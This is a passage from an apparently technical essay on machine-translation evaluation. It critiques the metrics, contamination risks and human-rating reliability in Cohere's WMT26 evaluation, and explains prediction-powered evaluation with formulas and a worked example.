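The sample is one story of two chapters, so a paired test on documents could not find a significant difference, and translating the story into nine languages adds no new source text. Each system handled only nine requests, so if the final score is an average over the languages, one failed request would lower North Small Translate's score from 48.9 to about 43.5.

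xCOMET is also a weak judge of the result, by Cohere's own evidence. The researchers tested metrics on 24,000 segments with human ratings in 10 languages. xCOMET put 44.9% of translation pairs in the right order (counting ties), a version of BLEU managed 43.7%, and a language-model judge 50.6%. They therefore used a judge for the main WMT26 comparison, but kept xCOMET for the long story. One of the nine target languages was Egyptian Arabic, for which xCOMET had scored Shy-hunyuan-MT far above GPT-4.1 in 2025. Nor can xCOMET detect whether names and tone stay consistent across the chapters.

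The tuning premise is better supported here. Cohere trained the model with a language-model judge as the reward, not xCOMET, and used no metric-guided selection in its WMT26 entry. Tuning is a greater concern in the main comparison, where the researchers scored the systems with a judging prompt they had also used while developing the model, but they chose a test set that came out after the model was finished.

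The long story had no such protection because it comes from the WMT25 test set, which has been public since 2025, and the researchers had used WMT25 data to track the model's progress across training stages. This does not show that the model had seen the story or its translations, but it makes the story a weaker test than a new one would be.

The paper also limits its claim of top performance to models with fewer than a trillion parameters, so the claim does not cover the largest commercial models. The paper discloses that its lead author helps organise WMT's general translation task.

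### Metrics chosen in advance, released outputs and human checks

The metrics that authors name in advance should differ from one another and from anything that the developers used in training or selection. An overlap metric, a learned metric and a language-model judge together are more informative than three versions of COMET.

Metrics often disagree about individual translations. The WMT25 organisers sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups, from worst to best, under each of five metrics. For 24% of about 370,000 translations, the highest and lowest groups across the five metrics were at least six steps apart. Reporting only the average of several metrics hides these disagreements.

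Publishing a system's outputs lets others check claims about it with metrics developed later. WMT releases the source texts, translations and human ratings, so Wu and colleagues could test new judges on the 2025 systems. If Cohere released its translations of the long story, anyone could see whether the low-scoring ones were incomplete.

Human ratings remain the most direct check, but automatic scores can influence which systems get rated. For English to Egyptian Arabic in 2025, Command A had the second-highest human rating of any system, 74.0, but it was the last of the larger systems to qualify for human evaluation under the automatic ranking. The next one, AyaExpanse-32B, was only 0.1 behind on a scale from 1 to 37 and received no human rating.

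Human ratings can also be unreliable. For English to Maasai, annotators gave the professional human translation 9.6 out of 100 and the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.8. The correlation between annotators was 0.17. These scores are weak evidence of any system's ability to translate into Maasai.

The rating protocol also affects which systems a human evaluation can separate. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compared protocols on eight systems. In one comparison, WMT's ESA ratings could not separate seven of them. In another, WMT's ratings divided the systems into four groups, the paper's own ESA ratings divided them into five, and a new protocol called RATE separated all eight. Finer distinctions are useful only if they are correct. Because the protocol can change the result, a human evaluation should specify it in advance, as an automatic evaluation should specify its metrics.

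### Prediction-powered evaluation

Gao and colleagues call their method of correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings prediction-powered evaluation. It estimates how much higher people would rate system A than system B on average:

1. Both systems translate the same segments, and a metric scores all the translations.
2. People rate both translations of L randomly chosen segments. The other U segments have only metric scores.
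3. For each segment, subtract B's metric score from A's to get ΔF. For the rated segments, do the same with the human ratings to get ΔY.
4. Combine the averages:

estimate = λ × mean(ΔF on unrated segments) + mean(ΔY − λ × ΔF on rated segments)

The weight λ sets how much the metric contributes. With λ = 0, the formula gives the plain average of the human ratings. With any other fixed λ, the metric's contribution has the same expected value in both terms and cancels, leaving only the human difference on average. This cancellation holds even if one developer tuned a system to the metric, because the tuning inflates ΔF on the rated segments too.

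The metric can still make the estimate more precise. The best weight is:

λ* = Cov(ΔY, ΔF) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(ΔF))

If ρ is the correlation between ΔY and ΔF, the variance of the estimate is then:

variance = (Var(ΔY) / L) × (1 − ρ² × U / (L + U))

Var(ΔY)/L is the variance from human ratings alone, so adding the metric can only reduce it. Because the formula squares ρ, even a metric that is negatively correlated with human ratings reduces the variance.

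The earlier example had 10,000 unrated segments, on which A led by 2.0 points on the metric, and 500 rated ones, on which it led by 2.5 points on the metric and 0.8 in the human ratings. Suppose that both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5. λ* is then 0.48:

| Method | Estimated lead of A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone, 10,500 segments | 2.02 | 0.20 | 1.64 to 2.41 |
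| Human ratings alone, 500 segments | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.95 to 2.55 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.92 | −1.50 to 2.10 |
| Combined, λ = 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.97 to 2.09 |

The metric alone gives a narrow interval and a highly significant lead, but with human ratings there is no clear winner. With the best weight on the metric, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 656 human-rated segments, a saving of 156. Giving the metric full weight (λ = 1) makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the metric.

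Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every segment. They treated the average over the full set as the truth, then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 whose ratings they hid. The 95% intervals from a language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX did.

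The savings depend on the metric, and detecting a small gap still takes many ratings. With the example's standard deviation of 20 points, people would have to rate about 780 segments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points. If the metric has a correlation of 0.5 and there are 20 unrated segments for every rated one, the number falls to about 600.

The method needs a score for each segment, so it works with averaged sentence-level BLEU but not with pooled BLEU. It also treats segments as independent, which understates the uncertainty when they come from a few long documents. With very few rated segments, the usual formula for the test can give too many false alarms, partly because it estimates λ from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues propose a randomisation test that performed better in their simulations.

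Most importantly, the segments that people rate must be a random sample of the texts the claim covers. WMT25 would not qualify, because its organisers had people rate the half of the segments that the systems had translated most differently. The metric's error may be different on the other half, so a correction based on the rated segments could be wrong for the full test set.
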